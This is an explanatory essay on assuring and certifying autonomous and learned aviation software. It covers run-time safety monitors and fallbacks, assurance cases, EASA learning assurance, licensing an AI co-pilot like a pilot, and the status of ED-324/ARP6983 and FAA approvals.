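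A fallback that suits one aircraft may not suit another. One of the standard's examples is a German cargo drone that ends its flight if it leaves its permitted area, so that it can't fly over a town. This would be unacceptable with passengers aboard. Hobbs and colleagues note that aircraft that can land vertically can come to rest somewhere safe, while fixed-wing aircraft can circle. Circling gives the pilot time to think until fuel runs low.

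### When the switch has to happen

Suppose the aircraft must stay above a certain height, the floor, and is descending at 10 metres a second. The monitor and switch take one second to act, during which the aircraft loses 10 metres. The fallback then accelerates it upwards at 5 m/s². Stopping the descent takes two seconds at an average of 5 metres a second, which costs another 10 metres. For a descent speed *v*, delay *τ* and upward acceleration *a*:

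height lost = *vτ* + *v*²/(2*a*)

The switch must therefore happen at least 20 metres above the floor. If the sensor could overstate the height by 5 metres, the monitor has to act when the reading is 25 metres.

An aircraft 12 metres above the floor at this speed has not yet broken a rule, but the fallback can no longer stop it from breaking one. Hobbs and colleagues therefore distinguish the states that the rules allow from the smaller set of safe states, from which the controller can keep obeying the rules indefinitely. A monitor has to check that the aircraft is in the smaller set.

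The result is sensitive to the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Height lost (m) |
|---|---|
| None | 20 |
| The co-pilot steepens the descent by 2 m/s² during the delay | 25.4 |
| The delay is two seconds | 30 |
| Ice on the wings halves the upward acceleration | 30 |
| The aircraft is descending at 20 metres a second | 60 |
| The fallback is a pilot who takes eight seconds to respond | 90 |

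Steepening the descent matters because the untrusted function is still in control during the delay, and the argument places no limits on what it might do. The monitor must therefore be designed for the worst command that the aircraft could carry out. Hobbs and colleagues also warn that a guarantee derived from a model is invalid if the real aircraft differs significantly from the model, as the iced one does.

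### The cost of caution

Adding a large margin for everything would make the monitor interrupt safe flights. Even the margin in the formula can do this. Suppose the co-pilot is levelling off gently, at 2.5 m/s², and will come level 2 metres above the floor. At 7 metres above the floor, it is still descending at 5 m/s. The formula requires 5 + 2.5 = 7.5 metres, so the monitor takes over. The aircraft would have stayed above the floor, but the formula allows for the descent continuing through the delay.

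If the sensor can be wrong by 5 metres in either direction, the co-pilot would have to level off 12.5 metres above the floor to be sure of avoiding a false alarm. The monitor adds a 5-metre margin in case the reading is too high, but the reading may instead be 5 metres too low.

The monitor also needs a rule for giving control back. If it does so as soon as the aircraft is safe, the co-pilot may resume its descent and trigger the monitor again a moment later. Nagarajan and colleagues warn about this rapid switching, which they call chattering. One remedy is to require a larger safety margin for returning control than for taking it.

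Choosing all these thresholds by hand is difficult. *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer, 2020) uses learning from rewards to decide when to switch, for autopilots that would cost too much to verify formally. A switching rule set by training, though, is a learned component in the part of the system that engineers most need to trust.

### An unconscious pilot over Arizona

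In the best-known success of run-time assurance, the untrusted function was a human pilot. In May 2016, a student flying an F-16 fighter passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. Hobbs and colleagues report that the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, shouted over the radio for him to recover. At about the third shout, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

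The aircraft descended at an average of more than 900 feet a second, so one more second of delay would have used up nearly a third of the remaining height.

This method is unusually well suited to preventing ground collisions because the ground doesn't move, engineers can map it in advance, and rolling level and pulling up is usually the right response. An airliner can't pull up nearly as hard as a fighter, so a similar monitor would have to act sooner and would interrupt more ordinary flying. The 2016 recovery is good evidence that the mechanism can work, but a single case is little help in estimating how often such a system misses a danger or takes over unnecessarily.

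### A network trained only on mornings

Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, reports a demonstration with a learned component. Like TaxiNet, the network estimated an aircraft's distance from the centre line using camera images. Cofer's team surrounded it with conventional monitors that made their own estimates:

- One added up velocity measurements from GPS.
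- Another looked for the line with ordinary edge and pattern detection.
- A third used the inertial system when the other two were unavailable.

A selector chose the estimate with the highest confidence, and another program then commanded normal speed, slow or halt. This command was based on both the aircraft's current position and where it would come to rest. Slowing shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to improve its estimate. With constant braking, halving the speed cuts the braking distance to a quarter. Slowing can also avoid an unnecessary stop on a runway, where a stationary aircraft may be in danger from other aircraft.

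The team deliberately trained the network on only morning pictures and then ran it at four in the afternoon. They also trained a network on afternoon pictures and ran it at noon. In both cases the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. The team generated the selector and the speed commands from formal specifications, with proofs of correctness. The demonstration shows that monitors can keep an aircraft safe despite a defect that their designers expected, but a few runs are not enough to establish how often the monitors would miss one in service.

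Cofer himself raises the more basic question of whether engineers can define monitors and a backup that are easier to verify than the network. For taxiing they probably can, because GPS measures much the same thing by other means and the aircraft can stop. This would be harder for a network that recognises a vehicle on the runway, because GPS gives no information about vehicles that don't report their positions.

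### Recognising unfamiliar pictures

Cofer's system also checked whether each picture resembled the training data. One way to do this is to train a second network to compress pictures and redraw them. A network trained only on morning pictures may redraw an afternoon picture badly, so a large difference between the original and the copy suggests that the picture is unlike the training data.

However, an unfamiliar picture is a poor indicator of error. The runway network might handle a strange picture correctly, or mistake a taxiway for a runway in a familiar one. Cofer gave the check a modest role, using it to help decide when the aircraft could resume after a temporary slow or halt command. The monitors that measured position provided the main protection.

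If the check wrongly flags 1% of familiar pictures and the camera takes 30 a second, it also raises a false alarm about every three seconds. Engineers could require 15 flagged pictures in a row before the fallback acts, but this adds half a second to the delay. It may not prevent many false alarms, since false flags tend to persist from one picture to the next.

### Monitors generated from written requirements

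A monitor's own code can contain mistakes. NASA has developed a language called Copilot for writing monitors. The name doesn't refer to an autonomous co-pilot. An engineer writes a condition on streams of sensor values, and Copilot generates a C program that evaluates the condition at every step, using a fixed amount of memory.

Dutle, Titolo and colleagues (2020), in *From Requirements to Autonomous Flight*, describe work in progress to generate monitors for ICAROUS, NASA's software for uncrewed aircraft. FRET generates past-time logic, which a further tool translates into Copilot. Their example requires an aircraft in flight to stay at least 250 feet from an intruder horizontally or 50 feet vertically. Either distance is enough, because an intruder 1,000 feet directly overhead is safe even though its horizontal distance is zero.

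This monitor detects a violation only once the aircraft are too close. Two drones approaching head-on at a combined 100 feet a second would cover the last 250 feet in 2.5 seconds. The monitor alerts an operator, who then has to act. Dutle and colleagues say that such monitoring can't enforce correct behaviour, so it doesn't switch to a fallback as run-time assurance does. ICAROUS has separate functions that predict conflicts and steer away from them.

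A monitor can also look ahead. Scott, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)*, wrote one in Copilot that uses the time until two aircraft will be closest. If *s* is their relative horizontal position and *v* their relative horizontal velocity, this time is

*t* = −(*s* · *v*)/(*v* · *v*)

The monitor raises an alarm when the aircraft meet both a horizontal condition and a similar vertical one. They meet the horizontal condition if they are too close now, or if they will pass too close and *t*, the distance between them divided by their closing speed, is below a limit. For an intruder 2,000 feet ahead and closing at 100 feet a second, *t* is 20 seconds.

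The paper mainly describes CopilotVerifier, a tool that proves that the generated C program does the same as the Copilot monitor. The tool first shows that the two start in matching states. It then shows that if their states match before a step and they receive the same inputs, they raise the same alarms and their states match afterwards. The two therefore agree however long the flight lasts.

Testing the tool on existing examples revealed several errors in Copilot, which its developers have corrected. In one, the sign of zero was 0 in the Copilot language but 1 in the generated C. A monitor that used the sign of the vertical speed could have treated level flight as a climb. NASA engineers also used the tool on monitors that flew on drones and warned of dangerous mode changes, such as switching to autopilot without a GPS signal.

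An engineer would need to record the proof's limits. It assumes that the C compiler works correctly. For rounded decimal numbers, it shows only that both programs perform the same operations in the same order, so both could have the same rounding error. The evidence that the drone monitors stayed within their time and memory limits came from tests and measurements, not from the proof. The proof can show that a requirement such as "250 feet" was translated correctly, but not that 250 feet is enough.

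### Monitoring one function or the whole flight

Most of these monitors watch one function or check one limit. Checking a function's outputs requires a set of requirements for that function, and learned components often lack them. Alves and colleagues therefore propose "pervasive" monitoring, in which a separate system compares the whole aircraft and its surroundings with models of safe flight. This system monitors the pilot's actions as well as the software's, because one purpose of an autonomous co-pilot is to catch human mistakes.

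| Event | Monitor on the runway network | Pervasive monitor |
|---|---|---|
| The network's answer jumps across the picture | Detects it | Detects it only if the flight becomes unsafe |
| The network steadily marks a taxiway | May find nothing odd | Can compare the flight path with a surveyed runway |
| The pilot flies too low by hand | Finds nothing | Detects it |

The two kinds can work together. Alves and colleagues estimate how good the pervasive monitor would have to be. Let *F* be the probability per hour that the aircraft, including its pilot and software, gets into a dangerous condition. Let *M* be the probability that the monitor misses it, and *A* the probability per hour of a false alarm. With *c₁* and *c₂* as the costs of a missed danger and a false alarm:

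risk per hour ≤ *c₁FM* + *c₂A*

For a missed danger that could destroy the aircraft, *FM* has to be about one in a billion. "Plucking a number from the air", they suggest that *M* should be at most 0.1, which engineers could justify if they were 90% sure that the monitor was perfect. They also suggest at most one false alarm in 10,000 hours, and describe this combination as demanding.

The figure of 0.1 is sufficient only if *F* is as low as one in 100 million hours. Verifying that by testing would take about 300 million hours without a failure. If engineers can show only that *F* is below one in 100,000 hours, the monitor may miss no more than one danger in 10,000, and 90% confidence that it is perfect is far too low.

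Their figures also imply a problem for the pilot. With *F* at one in 100 million hours and false alarms at one in 10,000, there would be about 11,000 false alarms for every real one. Alves and colleagues warn that pilots who can override a warning may stop heeding it, and conclude that designers should treat false alarms as fairly serious errors.

### A wrong altitude that looks normal

Suppose air traffic control clears the aircraft to five thousand feet, but the speech model hears four thousand and the pilot mistakenly confirms that altitude. The co-pilot descends smoothly, well above the terrain, with no other aircraft nearby. It stays within every limit on speed, bank and height, so a monitor that checks those limits does not intervene. The danger becomes apparent only when there is another aircraft at four thousand feet.

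*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that existing run-time filters focus on local safety, such as avoiding collisions or staying on the road. It proposes checking whether a high-level command still allows the vehicle to complete its journey, stay out of restricted areas and keep within its remaining budget. A similar check in an aircraft would reject a descent into a mountain or a diversion beyond the range of its fuel. It would accept a command to fly at four thousand feet, because that altitude is feasible.

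To catch a misheard clearance, the monitor needs separate information about what the controller said, such as a digital copy of the clearance. Without one, the co-pilot could read back the altitude it understood, so that the controller has a chance to notice the mistake. A second speech model would help only to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the first, and the same burst of static might cause errors in both.

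### Faults that affect the monitor too

The same difficulty arises when the runway network and its monitor share a camera. Suppose the network makes a dangerous error in one approach out of 1,000. If the monitor misses one in ten of these errors, it lets through one dangerous approach in 10,000. But if glare causes most of the errors, a monitor using the same camera might miss nine in ten, and so let through nine in 10,000. Engineers therefore need to know how often the monitor fails when the network has failed, which they can't learn by testing the monitor on ordinary approaches.

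Alves and colleagues therefore require the pervasive monitor's failures to be independent of those of every other aircraft and human function, and want the monitor to have a different design and be physically separate. These measures don't protect against errors in shared inputs. If every system receives the same wrong GPS position, the monitor will reach the same wrong conclusion as the others.

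Cofer's taxiing monitors use GPS, a camera and an inertial system, but they are not fully independent because they exchange data. The camera's estimate can reset the GPS position, and either can provide the inertial system's starting point. If the camera monitor followed the wrong painted line, a reset could pass its error to the GPS monitor and later to the inertial one. Safety engineers would have to weigh the benefit of correcting drift against this loss of independence.

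### Handing control to the pilot

A pilot acting as the fallback can handle situations that nobody foresaw, but the monitor is most likely to act when something unusual is happening, which is also when the pilot is busiest. Alves and colleagues note that at high workload a pilot's attention narrows and they become less able to process complex information. The software and the pilot may therefore fail at the same time, as the network and its monitor do in glare.

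One of the standard's examples reduces this problem by placing an automatic fallback between a learning autopilot and the pilot. Nagarajan and colleagues describe the pilot as a secondary backup who can disconnect the autopilot or take the controls. If the automatic fallback can hold the aircraft in a safe state until the pilot is ready, the aircraft no longer loses 90 metres of height when the pilot takes eight seconds to respond.

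Even an alert pilot may not be ready to take control. Alves and colleagues imagine a pilot who leaves the cockpit during an approach. While the pilot is away, air traffic control asks for a change of altitude, and the co-pilot complies. The pilot returns, sees the aircraft climbing and asks for control to descend. Alves and colleagues want the co-pilot to withhold control until it has briefed the pilot and the two have agreed on what to do next.

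Withholding control from the pilot is much harder to justify if the software, rather than the pilot, has failed. Alves and colleagues argue that a design that lets the crew override software failures can't also protect the aircraft from a malicious pilot, or from one whose incapacity looks like malice. They write that "there can be only one ultimate authority for any situation." A design that always lets the pilot in command override the autonomous co-pilot therefore gives up some protection against that pilot.

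This conclusion is convincing when the software can't tell the cases apart. Their example is a pilot who has a seizure while flying and kicks the rudder fully to one side. A pilot might also use a lot of rudder deliberately, to keep the aircraft straight after an engine failure. The co-pilot can check the engines, which may show which case it is. In other cases it might have to ask the pilot to respond, and an aircraft descending at 10 metres a second would lose another 50 metres during a five-second wait for an answer.

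## Assembling the evidence into a case for approval

A regulator deciding whether to approve the imagined co-pilot would receive proofs, test results, data records and monitor designs, each with its own assumptions. An assurance case connects them in a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, describe its parts as claims about the system or its surroundings, evidence, and argument. The evidence consists of observations, measurements and experiments that directly support some of the claims. The argument derives the other claims step by step, ending with one top claim.

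### A case for the runway detector

Suppose the top claim is that, on approaches within the runway network's declared domain, the co-pilot follows a dangerously wrong runway position at most once in 100,000 approaches. The supporting claims might look like this (all the figures are invented):

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Doubt that remains |
|---|---|---|
| The requirement says correctly which errors are dangerous | Analysis of the control loop; simulated approaches | The real aircraft may differ from the model |
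| The pictures represent the domain | Counts of pictures for each condition; checks of their labels | Nobody may have listed a condition that matters |
| The network makes a dangerous error on at most one approach in 1,000 | 3,000 approaches without one, at airports absent from training | Many of the approaches may be too alike to count separately |
| Small changes to a picture barely move the answer | Proofs around the test pictures | Weather changes pictures far more |
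| The network on the aircraft behaves like the one that developers trained | Comparison of the two on the same pictures; DO-178C evidence for the program that runs it | They may differ on other pictures |
| The monitor misses at most one in 100 of the network's dangerous errors | 300 such errors, all caught | The errors may be unlike those in service |
| The fallback is safe wherever it takes over | Calculations and flight tests of the go-around | Ice or damage may weaken the climb |

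The main step of the argument multiplies the network's error rate by the monitor's miss rate. If the network makes a dangerous error on one approach in 1,000 and the monitor misses one in 100 of those errors, one approach in 100,000 remains dangerous. Tests support each claim with 95% confidence, so both claims hold together with at least 90% confidence.

Evidence about the monitor would be the hardest to collect. A network that errs once in 1,000 approaches would make 300 errors only after about 300,000 ordinary approaches. Engineers would have to provoke errors instead, perhaps by simulating glare or wet tarmac, and then show that these resemble the errors that occur naturally.

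The top claim is also too weak for an airliner. Bloomfield and Rushby put the average flight at about 90 minutes, so one catastrophic failure in a billion hours is about 1.5 in a billion flights. If every uncaught dangerous approach ended in a crash, the pilot or some other protection would have to catch all but one in about 7,000 dangerous approaches to meet that rate. No feasible simulator trial could show that pilots are this reliable.

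Writing the case helps a reviewer see where evidence is missing, but it doesn't supply that evidence. The developer who writes the case also wants approval, which is a reason to have someone else challenge it. Bloomfield and Rushby want critics to argue against a case before anyone relies on it.

Engineers disagree about which claims the case for approval should rely on most. Some would focus on how developers trained the network, and others on the system around it. A third proposal is to examine the finished co-pilot the way authorities examine a human pilot.

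### Confidence from a controlled learning process

EASA's approach, called learning assurance, consists of planned activities that justify confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The resulting component must meet its requirements, work on new inputs from its domain and tolerate small disturbances. The argument resembles the one for DO-178C, in which a disciplined process gives reason to trust its product.

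Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the process as a W. Conventional development forms a V, going down from requirements to code and back up through tests, and learning adds a second V. For the runway network, the main steps would be:

1. Write requirements for the network's accuracy and define its operational design domain.
2. Collect and label pictures, check them against data requirements, and divide them into sets for training, tuning and final testing.
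3. Train the network and record how, so that engineers can trace each version to its data.
4. Measure its performance on independent pictures, and examine generalisation and robustness.
5. Convert it for the flight computer and show that the conversion has not degraded it.
6. Test it within the complete system.

Covering the domain requires a compromise because ten factors with five values each have far too many combinations to photograph. They have only 1,125 *pairs* of values, such as "wet runway" with "dusk", so developers could require pictures of every pair. Those pictures might still miss a failure that needs three conditions at once, such as a wet runway at dusk with its approach lights off.

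For generalisation, EASA's guidance asks developers for a numerical bound. One simple bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics. If a fixed network has an average error rate *e* on *n* independent test samples, then with 95% confidence its true error rate is at most

*e* + √(ln 20 / 2*n*)

With 10,000 independent pictures, the added margin is 1.2 percentage points. But if those pictures come from 50 airports and developers want to know how the network will do at other airports, treating each airport as one sample is safer. The margin is then 17 percentage points, even if the network made no errors in the test. The formula also assumes that developers chose the airports at random from all those in the domain.

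Horizon Europe, the European Union's research programme, funded MLEAP, a two-year project on this part of the process. EASA, which managed the project, reports that it aimed to find practical ways of complying with learning assurance. The project covered generalisation, data completeness, and robustness.

The fifth step needs its own evidence because developers usually train the network on powerful computers with software unsuitable for an aircraft. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that testing the software and hardware separately can't establish whether the installed network still matches the trained one, so engineers have to compare the two networks after integration. If the processor later changes, they have to work out which evidence to produce again.

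Formal methods can supply some of this evidence. The joint study by EASA and Collins Aerospace found them useful for robustness, stability and some intended behaviour. A proof about rounding could also support the comparison between the trained and installed networks. But no proof about the network can show that its training pictures represent the world's runways.

EASA also requires explanations for two groups. Engineers and investigators need to find out why the network behaved as it did, so the aircraft has to record the data they need. The pilot needs information simple and quick enough to use during an approach.

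According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA is concerned that the standard now being written for learning assurance emphasises the development process over evaluation of the finished component. Two teams could follow the same process and produce networks that disagree on a new picture. The FAA wants requirements for six characteristics and evidence that the finished component meets them. The characteristics are precision, behaviour inside and outside the domain, expected error, confidence in the output, sensitivity, and completeness of the data.

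Defenders can reply that learning assurance already includes tests of the finished network, which is a good point. They can also reply that DO-178C relies on process too, but this is weaker because conventional flight software has a long service record to support its process, while learned components have almost none.

Bloomfield and Rushby have a more basic objection. They welcome work that makes AI more reliable, but they think assurance requires a justified limit on how often failures will occur. Learning assurance can provide such limits, though the margins above are measured in percentage points. Those margins might be enough to justify a function whose failures are a nuisance, but they are far too wide to support a limit of one failure in a billion hours.

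### Confidence from the surrounding system

Bloomfield and Rushby call their position the dependability perspective. They think engineers cannot currently understand a learned component well enough to show that it has almost no faults, so engineers should expect it to fail and build the rest of the system so that its failures do little harm. Several layers of protection would surround the component, and the last would be conventional software that engineers can fully verify.

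They compare this with the older practice of using commercial software of uncertain origin in critical systems without trusting it. Assurance credit is how much a safety argument relies on a component behaving correctly. In the runway case, the claim that the network errs on at most one approach in 1,000 takes some credit for the network. A pure dependability case would take none. It would have to allow for the network being wrong every time, so the top claim would require a monitor that misses at most one in 100,000 dangerous errors.

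The problematic premise is that engineers can build a safeguard simpler than the component it protects. A monitor for the runway network can use a survey because runways rarely move, but the survey doesn't show when an airport has closed a runway for repairs. If the aircraft hasn't received the closure notice, software would have to recognise the markings or equipment on the tarmac, which brings back the problem of learned perception.

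Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that protection often depends on AI to perceive the surroundings, as when a self-driving car has to see other vehicles, and conclude that a system may need both perspectives. Their remedies include different components that are unlikely to make the same mistake, and very small operational design domains. A second network that only has to recognise the large cross painted on a closed runway would have a simpler task than one that has to interpret the whole scene, but it would still need learning assurance.

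Critics could also say that the dependability view treats the network as a replaceable part, while many accidents happen even though each part works correctly. Bloomfield and Rushby make much the same point, blaming analysts who draw the system's boundary too narrowly and warning that AI's ability to use language can extend that boundary. For example, if controllers learned that the speech model misheard quick instructions, they might speak differently to the aircraft using it, perhaps at the expense of others on the frequency, and a monitor inside the aircraft wouldn't detect that.

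I find the dependability view more convincing for anything that could destroy an aircraft, because it doesn't require evidence about the network that nobody can collect. It does require good evidence about the monitor, which may be almost as hard to get for perception.

### Licensing the co-pilot like a pilot

Authorities already entrust aircraft to pilots whose brains nobody can verify, and this is the starting point of the case for licensing an autonomous co-pilot. Costello and Xu's *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Aerial Vehicles Decision-Making* describes how the US Navy qualifies helicopter commanders. Over a posting of about three years, a candidate qualifies as second pilot, completes a syllabus, accumulates flight experience and passes an oral examination. The commanding officer then decides whether to trust the candidate's judgement when things go wrong. Costello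 and Xu call this a trust process, whereas certifying the helicopter is a process of reducing risk.

The part of the syllabus on landing where there is no prepared pad takes 17 training events and 36 flight hours. Software that passed 17 independent trials could still have a failure rate as high as 16%, at the 95% confidence level. Such a small sample is enough only because the candidate is a person, as in other pilot examinations.

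Software has some advantages over a human pilot when being assessed for approval. Evaluators can run it through a million simulated tests, and each copy behaves like the one that passed. An autonomous co-pilot also works beside a human who can correct it, so many of its mistakes would be recorded without causing accidents. But identical copies share their faults, so one unfamiliar kind of runway marking could cause the same error across the whole fleet.

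Supervised experience could then extend the licence gradually. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a related method called bootstrapping. Suppose assessors have examined a design and are 95% confident that it contains no relevant faults. After *n* hours without a failure, they can expect about 10*n* more without one. Testing for 10,000 hours without a failure would therefore support the first 100,000 hours of service, and experience from the first year would support operating a larger fleet the next year.

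A simple calculation shows how much depends on the initial confidence, *θ*. Suppose that any faulty version would fail at a constant rate *λ*. After *n* hours without a failure, the chance of at least one failure in the next 10*n* hours is

(1 − *θ*)e^(−*λn*)(1 − e^(−10*λn*)) / (*θ* + (1 − *θ*)e^(−*λn*))

The worst value of *λ* is low enough that the test would probably show no failures, but high enough that a failure would probably occur in service. For a 10,000-hour test, it is about one failure in 40,000 hours.

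| Confidence before testing | Greatest chance of a failure in the next 100,000 hours |
|---|---|
| 95% | 3.6% |
| 99.9% | 0.07% |

Even the lower figure means an average of about seven failures in a billion hours, which is above the target for catastrophic failures. So the assessors need very high confidence before the test begins. For conventional software, they get it by examining the design, since examining behaviour alone doesn't provide it. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the safety researcher Koopman's objection to bootstrapping that rests only on tests and accumulated experience, and they agree with it.

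Koopman also objects that the first passengers bear more risk than later ones. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that this is ethical as long as the estimated risk is tolerable from the start. They add that aviation investigates incidents and corrects faults. They cite a statistical model by Bishop in which such repairs considerably improve long-run safety, even when some are imperfect. But each correction changes the software, so assessors have to decide how much of the earlier experience still counts.

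A licence would also fit poorly with American policy, because one principle of the FAA's 2024 AI roadmap is to avoid treating AI as a person. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA wants responsibility to remain with designers and developers, who will have to show that the AI's decisions trace to requirements.

As a compromise, Costello and Xu suggest using the people who examine pilots as a source of requirements. They interviewed senior naval officers and followed junior pilots through their training. The Navy's procedure for choosing a landing site covers size and slope, wind, elevation, escape route and engine power. They turned this procedure into a specification, checked it with a theorem prover and derived a protocol for the software. The software may choose its own landing spot within set limits, but reverts to predetermined behaviour if it reaches a limit.

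Four officers agreed that the protocol adequately modelled a qualified commander, provided that its assumptions were valid. Costello and Xu acknowledge that some of those assumptions contain judgement calls. For example, the software might have to determine whether a landing zone is clear. A proof that it acts correctly on the answer doesn't show that it can get the answer from a camera. Still, this seems a better use of examiners than having them give a pass mark, because it leaves written requirements that other people can criticise.

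### The European proposals

EASA classifies AI into four levels by how it shares work with people, as set out in its paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September (EASA, 2026). The examples below are only illustrations.

| AI level | Role of the AI | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information with no link to a decision | Sorting old flight recordings |
| 1 | Assists a person | Showing an altitude that the pilot then enters |
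| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | Flying an approach while the pilot supervises |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | Flying without a pilot |

These numbered levels are separate from assurance levels A to E, which depend on the harm a failure could cause. A Level 1 assistant may still need a high assurance level if pilots are likely to follow its bad advice.

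Issue 02 of EASA's Concept Paper, from March 2024, explains what evidence the agency expects for AI levels 1 and 2. EASA describes it as a set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance, and can apply it to individual certification projects. One of its worked examples, a visual landing guidance system developed with Daedalean, is similar to the imagined runway network. Issue 02 also notes that, because of aviation's safety standards, some applicants are moving back towards knowledge-based AI, which reasons from explicit rules or facts.

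Proposed Issue 03 followed on 3 June 2026. According to EASA (2026), it adds:

- reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards, as the experimental co-pilot did when it learned when to warn
- symbolic AI, which includes logic-based and knowledge-based systems
- Level 3 operations, where the human may be at a remote location or absent.

With the addition of symbolic AI, the guidance could affect even a co-pilot with no learned component, such as the Soar program, which is made of hand-written rules. Comments closed on 12 August, and EASA does not appear to have published a final Issue 03 by late October.

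EASA is developing the formal rules separately. On 10 November 2025, it published NPA 2025-07, a proposal containing detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. EASA presents the proposal as a response to the European Union's AI Act, with a framework that could later extend to more areas of aviation. Ryan reported in September 2026 that the comment period had closed in March, that EASA had not yet responded to the comments, and that a second proposal, for particular domains, was still to come. The second proposal apparently had not appeared by late October.

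EASA's conference paper recommends that regulators using such material ask an applicant what the system should *not* be used for, and whether the human's role is realistic in abnormal conditions. It says that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It also suggests that an AI-based development tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. A language model that drafts temporal logic could be exempt, but only if the engineers check every formula.

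### A standard still in draft

Regulators usually approve software through standards that industry has agreed on. The intended standard for machine learning is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. The joint EUROCAE and SAE International committee writing it began work in 2019 and first published a statement of concerns.

SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA that August, gave June 2026 as the committee's planned publication date for the standard. A first ballot had produced about 1,800 comments, and EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited more until mid-September. In late October 2026, the committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December. The target date for two reports, one on reinforcement learning and one on use cases, is 30 June 2027.

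According to the 2025 presentation, the first edition will cover only components that learn from labelled examples before they enter service and don't change afterwards. Developers won't be able to use it above assurance level C. It will treat the network and the processing of its inputs and outputs as one unit, so the same assurance process would cover a fault in the weights and a fault in how the software crops a runway picture.

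The standard leaves human factors and information security to other reports. This is a serious omission for a co-pilot, because a developer could meet the standard without showing that the pilot understands what the software proposes.

The level limit matters even more for the runway network. Without protection, the network would start at Level A, like the sensor rule. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee has no agreed guidance for Levels A and B, and that EASA will not initially accept learned components at those levels. EASA also won't lower a component's level just because it is part of a larger system. Developers would have to show that independent protection makes the consequences of a network failure less severe, and persuade the regulator to assign the network Level C or lower on that basis.

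### What authorities have approved

The FAA has worked from individual projects instead of writing general guidance first. In its roadmap, it prefers to use existing certification methods where they are adequate and to start gradually, with functions whose failure would do little harm. When a project raises a new question, the FAA and the applicant record an agreed answer in an issue paper.

The clearest example is the Collins Aerospace network that recommends a cruising altitude. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, report that the FAA approved an issue paper on how the company could show compliance. Collins had described the network, its domain, its training data, and its test results. The function has assurance level D because the pilot decides whether to follow its advice.

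Level D avoids much of the difficulty. DO-178C requires no structural coverage at that level, so it doesn't matter that one input would exercise all the network's code. Bloomfield and Rushby loosely associate Level D with one failure in 1,000 hours, and 3,000 hours of testing without a failure could support that figure. For Level C they suggest one failure in a million hours, which would take about three million hours of failure-free testing to support.

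An approved issue paper settles how an applicant may demonstrate compliance but doesn't establish that a product complies. Bezzecchi and colleagues do not report that Collins has put the function into service. They expected Europe's first formal approvals of learned functions by the end of 2025, but it is unclear whether any followed. In 2026, Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* still described AI as having to move beyond decision support. Merlin's speech system has passed a review in New Zealand but has not yet received final certification.

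A developer who wants to sell in both the United States and Europe may have to prepare two sets of evidence. AVweb (2026) reported that the FAA and EASA agreed at their 2026 conference to work on harmonising approvals for advanced technologies and to speed up the introduction of automated flight deck systems. Bezzecchi and colleagues recommend joint pilot projects, in which both agencies would examine the same component and could find out where they disagree before the developer finishes it.
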